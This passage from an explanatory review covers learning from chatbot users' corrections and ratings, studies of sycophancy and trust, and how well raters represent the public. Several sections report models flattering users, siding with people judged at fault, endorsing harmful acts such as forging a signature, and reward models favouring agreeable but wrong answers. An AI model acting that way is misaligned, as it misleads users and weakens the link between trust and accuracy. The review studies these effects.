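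A model also summarised each user's messages in a persona, a list of up to five points about how that person likes the chatbot to respond. Jin and colleagues put the persona in the prompt and trained on the pairs with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Like KTO, it scores each answer by how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

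s(answer) = β × log(p_new(answer | conversation, persona) / p_start(answer | conversation, persona))

The vertical bar means "given". Training then makes the following as high as possible, on average:

log σ(s(revision) − s(original))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section, with the change in an answer's probability as its score. Before training, both scores are 0, so the formula gives the revision a 50% chance of being preferred. If β is 0.1 and the logarithm reaches 5 for the revision and −5 for the original, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the chance rises to 73%.

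Because the prompt includes the user's persona, the model can learn to give shorter answers to people who keep asking for them and more background to people who ask for that. Williams and colleagues' model singled out gullible users in the same way. Jin and colleagues partly guarded against this by telling Llama to keep its revisions within safety and ethical guidelines, even if the user suggested otherwise.

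The personas may not always describe one person. Several people can share an internet address, and Zhao and colleagues noticed that some users' addresses changed mid-conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyzes a later and larger release of WildChat, presents its findings about individual users cautiously.

To test the method, Jin and colleagues held back the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 judged whether the user would prefer each new reply or ChatGPT's original one. The most informative baseline is a model trained the same way on answers that Llama wrote from scratch, without seeing the complaint. The first four rows of the table show how often each model beat ChatGPT, and the last two show scores on general benchmarks.

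| | Llama before training | Trained on fresh answers | Trained on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the user's persona | 38.2% | 52.5% | 54.6% |
| Follows instructions | 30.6% | 41.3% | 45.5% |
| Overall | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| Overall, with persona in the prompt | 31.3% | 47.3% | 54.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

Training on revisions raised the overall figure by 19.5 points, while training on fresh answers raised it by 13.8, so the users' complaints account for the remaining 5.7. On the general benchmarks, the complaints added about a point or less. They helped most when the model also had the persona in its prompt. In that case, the model trained on revisions gave replies that fitted the user's preferences 62.5% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the model trained on fresh answers. That makes sense if much of what users type is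 about their own tastes.

Ten people also compared replies, and preferred those from the model trained on revisions over those from the untrained Llama 72.6% of the time. But this doesn't show that the complaints helped, because the model trained on fresh answers might have done nearly as well.

The results also depended heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues kept only English speakers with between 3 and 100 conversations who gave meaningful feedback, which left 1,268 users. They then used a reward model to discard revisions that scored worse than the original, along with pairs that seemed to come from poor prompts. With this second stage, training on revisions improved results by 23.4 points instead of 2.5 on the tests with real users' conversations, and by 17.7 instead of 3.3 on the general benchmarks. A reward model that had not learned from these users therefore strongly influenced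 which of their wishes the training reflected.

### Whether the judges hid the benefit

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that studies such as Liu and colleagues' underrated feedback because the models that judged the answers were biased against it. To test this, they first had a model add four kinds of error to good answers to 500 hard questions, which gave 2,000 faulty answers. One error removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the faulty answers with and without a short message explaining how to fix the error.

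Don-Yehiya and colleagues did the same with 1,000 real complaints from public collections of conversations. Both models fixed the problem more often when given the complaint. The larger model's success rate rose from 70% to 89%, and the smaller model's rose from 26% to 53%.

Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions, it more often preferred the one written without the complaint, by 55% to 33% for the larger model and 52% to 35% for the smaller. This preference could have been reasonable if both revisions had fixed the problem and one was better written. So the researchers looked at the cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem. Gemini preferred that revision in just 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

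Style may explain much of this. Revisions made without feedback more often changed tone, layout or length, while those made with feedback more often corrected the content. The judge could usually detect the planted errors, choosing the good answer at least 96% of the time over a copy that differed only in the error. But once both answers had been rewritten, it seems to have often preferred the more polished answer to the more correct one.

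The figures for real conversations are less reliable than they look. Gemini 3.1 Pro decided whether a revision had fixed the problem by checking whether it addressed the complaint, which favours revisions written with the complaint in view. People checked 65 of these decisions, and their agreement with the model was weak (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The same decisions determined which cases went into the 34% and 54% figures, so if many of them were wrong, some of the judge's apparent mistakes were not mistakes.

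The planted errors are better evidence because the kappa for them was 0.81. When only the revision that used feedback fixed the error, the judge chose that revision 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller. The judge therefore missed the only correct answer nearly half the time for the larger model, which is a serious problem for this kind of research, whatever the exact figure for real conversations.

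But the bias explains only part of Liu and colleagues' results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge compared revisions without seeing the complaint. Liu and colleagues tested their reward model both with and without the complaint. Including it removed most of the disadvantage for revisions (from 9% to 44% on WildChat) but didn't give them an advantage.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also trained no models, and only expect their findings to carry over to training. The best evidence on that comes from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Their method has the model recalculate how likely each word of its answer was, given the user's next message. Training then shifts each word's probability in the same direction as that message did. If a user complains that they wanted only a yes or no, for instance, the model learns to drop the explanation.

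Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback raised its score from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a model as judge, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller and the score on hard maths and coding prompts fell slightly. A judge model's preferences can't explain the small gain on IFEval. Users' corrections seem to improve models a little, and biased judging is probably not the main reason the improvement is small.

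### A correction for everyone or a wish for one person

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe, and it says to boil dried spaghetti for two minutes. If the user replies that it needs about ten, the correction would improve the answer for anyone who asks. If the user replies that the recipe should be vegan, the chatbot should change this recipe, but the reply doesn't show what other people want. A developer who trains on both messages in the same way will get a model that gives the right cooking time but also leaves out cheese for people who didn't ask for a vegan recipe.

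Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the vegan recipe as an example of feedback unsuited to general training. They used Gemini 3 Flash to classify each real complaint as general if it would improve the answer for other people asking the same question. Complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems or missing essentials were meant to count as general, but not those about taste or personal circumstances. The model classified 47.9% of the complaints as general, and a person who reviewed 165 of its decisions agreed with 86%. The tests on real conversations used only the general complaints.

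*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard and split each message into separate points. In feedback from WildChat users, Qwen3-8B classed 19.4% of the points as requirements that any valid answer should meet, 42.9% as optional refinements, such as adding an analogy, and 37.7% as giving no reliable guidance on the original task. The two studies counted different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that developers should not apply most user requests to everyone.

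Personal wishes are still useful if the model applies them to the right person. Jin and colleagues do this with personas. Li and colleagues instead trained two small add-ons to the model, one on the requirements and one to decide when an optional refinement suits a new request. Tests with simulated users understate the difficulty. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97% of tasks with simulated users, but only about 50% with real ones.

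### What corrections reveal about values

General corrections are good evidence about quality. When a user points out that a date is wrong or that code doesn't run, someone can check the claim, and nearly everyone would want the error fixed. Personal wishes instead show what a user happens to like. Jin and colleagues examined the preferences their personas mentioned most often, which concerned expertise, detail, tone and structure. Of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% seemed to prefer serious, formal replies and only 4.9% casual and funny ones. Training on heart reactions, by contrast, had made Meta's assistant more cheerful. This suggests that typed messages and clicks can give a developer quite different ideas of what people like, though the two groups of users also differed.

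None of this is much evidence of what a society would endorse. The landlord from the first section could type a clear correction asking for a more threatening letter, and a model that learned from it would get better at frightening tenants. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. Jin and colleagues' instruction to follow safety guidelines would probably help, but those guidelines come from the developer, not from users.

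Some users type moral objections, for example that the chatbot shouldn't suggest meat at all because killing animals is wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sorting instructions have no category for this, and a model following them would probably group it with the request for a vegan recipe, as one person's preference. That may be right for a cookery question, but it means the sorting removes many of the messages in which users express values. Keeping these messages would not solve the problem, since a single objection doesn't show how many other people share it. Liu and colleagues leave open whose preferences a model should follow.

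## Experiments on feedback and trust

Typed corrections can make a model's answers slightly better, and better answers ought to earn more trust. But feedback can also change trust in three ways without improving any answers. Training on approval may teach a model to win people's trust whether or not it is right. Asking users for feedback may itself change how they see the system. And people who never rate an answer may trust a chatbot more, or accept its rules more readily, if they know the public had a say in those rules. Researchers have studied the first possibility far more than the second, and there is little direct evidence on the third.

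### What people's ratings reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered:

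P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the gap between the two scores calculated from the features. No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

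Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and had crowdworkers choose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers usually chose the explanation, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model used for Claude 2 did worse, scoring the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful answer corrected the user without any explanation, the model scored the sycophantic one higher 95% of the time, which may partly reflect a reasonable penalty for curt answers.

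A preference for agreement is worrying mainly when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, therefore had a model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the rejected one did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena (the former name of LM Arena) and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements by annotators in five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

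The result is less reassuring for companies that train on their own users' reactions. Of the three datasets, only Chatbot Arena records the choices of ordinary users, and they preferred agreement more strongly when they made an invalid claim about morals or relationships (23.4 points) than when they made a valid factual one (14.2 points). For invalid claims of the same kind, annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The two groups judged different conversations, so differences between the people may not explain the whole gap.

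### Trust in a chatbot that takes your side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both people's preference for an answer and their trust in the model that wrote it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed something a user had done or was planning to do.

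On 3,027 requests for personal advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. Cheng and colleagues report that, overall, models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, which seems to be the average of the three results in percentage points.

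In one of the cases, described by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular reply on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home because there were no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

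For the advice requests and the harmful acts, the percentages count only answers that clearly took a side. A typical model took a side on 885 of the advice requests, fewer than a third, so a user asking for advice would get outright approval much less often than the reported percentage.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. The table shows how much approval changed the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

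| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
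| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The gains in trust are modest, at around half a point. The replies had a larger effect on how people saw their own conduct, and also affected what they wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of the participants who received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50% of those who received approving ones. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

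In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed person more, but approval from the AI changed their view of the conflict by about as much, so being wary of AI in general evidently did not protect them from its influence.

The experiments included no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so they can't show whether approval raised trust or disapproval lowered it. In either case, a company would have an incentive to choose approval. In the live chats, the researchers also heard only the participant's side, and some participants may have been in the right. This is less of a problem in the imagined conflicts, where the forum had already judged the person at fault.

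### How much agreement people want

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that making a chatbot more sycophantic than usual did not increase trust in it. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot, which was either ordinary or instructed to be more sycophantic.

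The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. But after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the outcome, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. The likely reason is that it still gave people information they hadn't considered, and they partly allowed for its bias.

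Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weak evidence that they were slightly less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot, and newer ones were no more sycophantic than older ones.

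In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was the ordinary model, two were sycophantic, and one agreed less than usual, with instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. Participants gave this last version an average of 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary model. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

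These results are consistent if trust rises as a model goes from challenging people to agreeing with them as much as chatbots usually do, and then levels off or falls as the model becomes more agreeable. Cheng and colleagues compared clear approval with clear disapproval, so they would have seen the rise. Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to an ordinary chatbot, so they would have seen the levelling off or fall. The subject probably matters too, since someone choosing an investment wants to get it right, while someone who has just quarrelled with a friend may mainly want to hear that it wasn't their fault. If this explanation is right, companies have little reason to make their chatbots more sycophantic than they are now, but they could still lose trust by making them less so.

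That loss of trust may be avoidable. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both the model's manner and its willingness to disagree, and participants also found the accuracy-first version less respectful. If they were reacting mostly to its manner, a chatbot that disagreed more tactfully might keep their trust.

### Praise is easier to notice than agreement

People can usually tell when a chatbot is being sycophantic. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated a chatbot designed to be highly sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than one designed not to be. Noticing sycophancy can reduce trust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, quotes a user who found the flattery annoying and could no longer trust the model's evaluations. However,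 only about 1.3% of the discussions raised such a problem, and some users welcomed the validation.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) tested the effects of praise and agreement separately. They had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with a GPT-4o chatbot that either adopted the user's opinion or kept giving both sides. Within each group, the chatbot's tone was either complimentary or neutral. Participants then rated its authenticity on a seven-point scale.

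| | Adopted the user's opinion | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. People trusted a chatbot more if it seemed authentic, so Sun and Wang infer that agreement can lower trust when it comes with praise and raise it when it doesn't. The interaction effect was small and influenced trust only indirectly, through perceived authenticity. But Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their first experiment, where approval raised trust in the AI's integrity less when the reply was warm and human-like.

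User complaints may be an unreliable way to detect sycophancy. Users objected to the April 2025 GPT-4o update because its praise was absurd. A model that agreed with them just as often in a measured, professional tone might have drawn few complaints and earned more trust.

### A worked example of misplaced trust

Trust is useful when it rises with accuracy, because people then rely most on the systems that deserve it. An agreeable chatbot breaks that link. Suppose someone has 100 yes-or-no questions about which medicines they can safely take together, and already has a view on each. They are right about 70 and wrong about 30. (These numbers are invented.)

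A frank chatbot answers 90% of the questions correctly, whatever the user thinks. It confirms 63 of the user's 70 correct beliefs and wrongly disputes the other 7. It corrects 27 of the 30 mistakes and wrongly confirms 3. An agreeable chatbot confirms everything. If the user can judge an answer only by comparing it with what they already believe, the two look like this:

| | Frank chatbot | Agreeable chatbot |
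|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 70 |
| Answers that seem correct to the user | 66 | 100 |
| User's mistakes corrected | 27 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The user will trust the less accurate chatbot more. By following it, they end up with 30 wrong answers instead of 10.

With the agreeable chatbot, the user makes the same 30 mistakes they would have made alone. The chatbot becomes harmful when it stops them from looking elsewhere. If they would otherwise have asked a pharmacist about a random half of the questions, they would have corrected about 15 of the mistakes. If they don't ask because the chatbot agreed with them, they make all 30. Too little trust can be just as harmful, because someone who ignores the frank chatbot whenever it disagrees with them also makes 30 mistakes.

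Real users sometimes find out whether a chatbot was right, which should bring their trust closer to its accuracy. They can test a recipe or a piece of code themselves. Advice about a quarrel is harder to check, because a friend who never received an apology may stop calling without explaining why.

Naveed and Fain's measurements show a similar reversal. They had a simulated user repeatedly press each version of the model to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, and the most sycophantic one 9%, although all the versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test without such pressure. Participants had trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one, but they had been discussing policy questions with no agreed answer, so they had little chance to notice how reliable it was. The experiment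 doesn't show that they would still have preferred the ordinary version after seeing it accept wrong answers under pressure.

### Correcting a system and controlling it

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that asking people for feedback reduced their trust in the system. They had expected it to increase trust, at least when the system improved in response.

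Researchers showed 153 online workers 90 images in which an AI had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and made mistakes in 18 of the images. One group corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones, and believed the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. The other group only marked each image as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers. In each group, some people saw the system's accuracy rise from 70% to 90% over three rounds, while others saw it stay the same or fall.

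The people who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less. The difference in trust was fairly small (the type of feedback explained about 5% of the variation in ratings), but it appeared even when the system improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing mistakes makes them more memorable. Participants could approve a correct image in a moment but had to delete and redraw boxes on a wrong one.

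But the group that made corrections also believed that the system was learning from them. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested the effects of correcting and of this belief separately in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, combining some of the 2020 data with new participants for a total of 107 people. Neither had a significant effect on trust. People who redrew boxes were more inclined to think the system had got worse, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

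In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, participants checked a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some also edited the list of words that had led the system to its answer. Trust again did not differ significantly between people who gave more feedback, less or none. Of these experiments, only the original one from 2020 supports the claim in Honeycutt and colleagues' abstract that giving feedback lowered trust when there was an objectively right answer. The later experiments may have been too small to detect a modest effect. A cautious reading is that making people correct obvious errors doesn't raise their trust and may lower it a little.

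Some research seems to point the other way. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) studied people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. They paid participants for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

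Both findings can be true, partly because the researchers measured different things. Honeycutt and colleagues asked people how reliable a system was, while Dietvorst and colleagues recorded whether people chose to use one. Someone can think a satnav is unreliable and still use it, because they can ignore its bad directions. The benefits to participants also differed. When people adjusted a forecast, their adjustments immediately changed a result that affected their pay, whereas those who redrew boxes were doing work for a system they would never use again.

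Honeycutt and colleagues offer another explanation, that feedback hurts trust when it concerns objective errors but not when it expresses a person's own judgement. They did not compare the two kinds of feedback in a single experiment, and forecasts also turn out right or wrong, so control over the result seems the better explanation.

A thumbs-down button gives users very little control. It doesn't change the answer in front of them, and they usually never learn what happened to their rating. A typed correction is closer to adjusting a forecast, because the model immediately gives a new answer. If control is what matters, typed corrections should do more than ratings to keep people using a chatbot after it makes a mistake, provided the second answer is better. The experiments in which people corrected a system don't test this directly, because participants had to give feedback, while chatbot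 users do so only when they choose to.

### Knowing that the public had a say

Public input could affect trust even among people who took no part in it, but the closest available evidence does not measure this effect. In the most direct test, researchers would describe the same chatbot and rules to everyone, but tell some people that company staff had written the rules and others that a panel of the public had. They would then ask participants how far they trusted the chatbot and whether they thought the rules were legitimate, meaning that whoever wrote them had a right to set them.

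Some of the research concerns groups of people without any AI. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) describe two experiments from the 1990s on what psychologists call voice, the chance to give your opinion before someone else decides. Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza found in 1995 that team members trusted their leader more if the leader considered their input. Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke found in 1996 that people thought a decision procedure was fairer if they could contribute to it. In both experiments, asking for people's input and then ignoring it reduced trust.

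Those participants spoke for themselves, but on a public panel perhaps a thousand people speak for millions who weren't invited, so the effect may not carry over. Someone who wasn't invited might feel represented by panelists like themselves, or might see them as strangers with no more right to decide than the company's staff.

In a 2020 experiment in Germany by Starke and Lünich, people considered decisions in public administration less legitimate when an AI made them than when humans did, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes. They considered the decisions more legitimate if the AI only supported human decision-makers. This suggests that people care who makes a decision, but the experiment did not compare members of the public with company staff as decision-makers.

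Surveys record what people say would increase their trust, which may differ from what actually would. In *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), the measures respondents considered most important included national laws, transparent communication by AI providers, and education. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites a British survey in which a large majority felt unable to influence how AI develops. It describes plans to study whether feeling powerless makes people distrust the institutions that govern AI.

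If an experiment found that public input raised trust in a chatbot, it would matter what people were trusting the chatbot to do. A panel's approval is a reason to think that many people can accept a chatbot's rules on, say, political questions, but it is not evidence that the chatbot can correctly say which medicines are safe to take together. Someone who trusted its medical answers more because of that approval would be making the same kind of mistake as the user in the worked example.

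The test should also include rules that participants dislike. People readily accept a procedure that gives them what they want, so a public panel would be valuable mainly if it helped people who disagree with the outcome accept it anyway. If people react to companies as they did to team leaders in the 1995 experiment, a company that consults the public and then ignores the answer could end up less trusted than if it had not consulted them at all.

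## How far users and their feedback represent the public

A company that wants to consult the public must first decide who the public is. Dai's *Who is the public?* (2026) describes three competing answers: a product's users, the participants in a study or poll, and anyone who wants to report a problem. Users' conversations are real, but they rarely show why someone asked or what happened afterward. Researchers can ask recruited participants about both, but the setting is artificial and the sample includes only people willing to take part, often for $10 an hour or less. People who volunteer reports can raise problems that no researcher had thought of, but nobody knows how many others had the same experience and didn't report it.

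A thumbs-up may not reflect a society's values, for three reasons. Users may differ from the public, the users who choose to react may differ from those who don't, and a quick reaction may differ from what the same person would conclude after some thought.

### Who uses chatbots

The estimated gender balance of ChatGPT's users has changed quickly. In late 2022 and early 2023, around 80% of them had typically masculine first names, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. By June 2025, 52% had typically feminine names, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people with feminine names now account for most of its use worldwide. (OpenAI doesn't ask users their gender, so it estimates gender from first names and leaves out names that aren't typical of either.) Users with feminine names are furthest ahead in countries such as Brazil, Colombia and Poland,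 and those with masculine names in countries such as Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali.

More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, but OpenAI measures growth from each region's own starting point, so this doesn't show that people there use ChatGPT as much as people elsewhere. Younger users still send the most messages, according to Thrive Agency, a marketing firm that republishes OpenAI's tables, but the share from older users is rising.

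Age affects what the feedback is about. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that in conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, younger people concentrated on education and programming, while older people focused more on finance, content creation and religion. A company whose ratings come mostly from young people will learn more about how to help with homework than about how to discuss religious doubts.

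Feedback also goes out of date as the user base changes. Judging by names, four-fifths of the users providing ratings in early 2023 would have been male. A reward model trained on those ratings and still in use in 2025 would have reflected the tastes of that earlier group.

Other chatbots have narrower audiences. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 American adults found that 90% had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude. Nearly half of American adults therefore could not have knowingly influenced Claude by rating its answers.

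### Claude's users and the American public

Late in 2025, Anthropic questioned both its own users and a sample of the American public. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, which asked set questions and could follow up on the answers. The interviewer asked what AI would do for people if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI might develop in ways contrary to their values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

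Anthropic (2026) reported the survey of Americans in June. YouGov, a polling company, recruited people aged 16 and over from its online panel, with quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity in each state. The results were weighted to match the population. Respondents chose their top three hopes from a list of 17, then marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them and how much.

| | Interviews with Claude users | Survey of Americans |
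|---|---|---|
| People | 80,508 in 159 countries | 51,993 in the United States |
| Dates | One week in December 2025 | 1 November to 11 December 2025 |
| Most common hopes | Professional excellence 18.8%, personal transformation 13.7%, life management 13.5% | Curing diseases 48%, helping people with disabilities 36%, technological progress and an easier life 23% each |
| Most common worries | Unreliability 26.7%, jobs and the economy 22.3%, loss of human autonomy 21.9% | Job loss 64%, dependence on AI for thinking 56%, misinformation 52% |

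The survey and the interviews measured worry about jobs too differently for the table to show that Americans worry three times as much as Claude users do. Interviewees had to think of the subject themselves, while survey respondents only had to recognise it on a list, and the survey counted even people who were "somewhat worried". The hopes differ partly for a similar reason. Someone asked "what would AI do for you?" is unlikely to begin with cancer research, and Claude assigned each interviewee only one main hope. The interviews were also worldwide, while the survey covered one country.

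The survey itself allows a fairer comparison, because people who use AI and people who don't answered the same questions. Of those who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. A company that asked only daily users would have underestimated the national level of worry by ten points. Dependence on AI worried 46% of daily users and 62% of non-users. Experience with AI may reassure people, or optimists may be quicker to take it up, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

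Heavy AI users are a poor guide to how worried the public is about AI, but a reasonable guide to what it wants from regulators. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home, and these heavy users were disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated. They trusted AI companies more than other people did and were less keen to slow AI down. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of Americans overall, and they wanted much the same things from it in all eight areas that Anthropic asked about.

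The interviews were also unbalanced geographically. Nearly half of the interviewees lived in North America or Western Europe, and only about 2,000 lived in sub-Saharan Africa, which has around 15% of the world's people. Weighting the regions by population would change the main result, that 67% viewed AI positively, by only a few points, because negative views ranged only from 24% in sub-Saharan Africa to 36% in Western Europe. But weighting can't add the views of people who don't use Claude, or who use it and didn't want to discuss AI with an AI. Only 15% of the Americans surveyed trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, and people who distrust a company probably seldom volunteer for its interviews.

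Anthropic says what it learns from such interviews helps shape how it builds Claude. The interviews are a good source of ideas because people raised things a questionnaire might have missed, but they don't reliably measure how much weight a society gives each concern. For example, only 3% of interviewees raised harm to children and other vulnerable people, while in the survey child safety was one of only two areas where most Americans wanted more than a minimal role for government.

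### A small group of raters can reverse the majority

Most users never react to messages. Meta AI's users give hearts to about one message in a thousand, and those who do react are unlikely to be a random sample. Some may just have noticed the button when others didn't. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a study with the online marketplace eBay, describes user feedback as a potentially representative way to monitor AI, but its review of current feedback tools found that they were often hard to find and used unclear terms.

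To see how much this could matter, suppose that a company gives 100,000 people a chatbot with a warmer tone. Most use it for practical tasks and are mildly against the change. A small group uses it for companionship, likes the change, and rates answers much more often. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Practical users | Companionship users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
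| Like the warmer tone | 40% | 90% | 42.5% |
| Give a rating | 1% | 20% | 2% |
| Thumbs-up | 380 | 900 | 1,280 |
| Thumbs-down | 570 | 100 | 670 |
| Approval among raters | 40% | 90% | 66% |

The company sees 66% approval for a change that most of its users dislike. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because ten times as many users behaving the same way would produce the same 66%. In general, with groups of size n, reaction rate r and true approval p,

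approval among raters = sum of (n × r × p) / sum of (n × r)

so a group's influence depends on its reaction rate as much as on its size. Here the majority flips as soon as companionship users are 4.75 times as likely to rate as everyone else. The company could give their ratings less weight, but only if it knew who they were. Even that would fail if, within each group, people who liked the new tone were more likely to press a button than people who didn't.

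The people rating a model can also change while the model stays the same. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values. These conversations became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025.

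New versions of Claude may have contributed, but so may a change in who gives feedback. Suppose 90 of every 100 ratings concern failed tasks and 10 concern personal problems. If a better model halves the number of failed tasks, personal conversations rise from 10% to 18% of ratings, even though people confide in the chatbot no more than before. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

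### What people volunteer on Reddit

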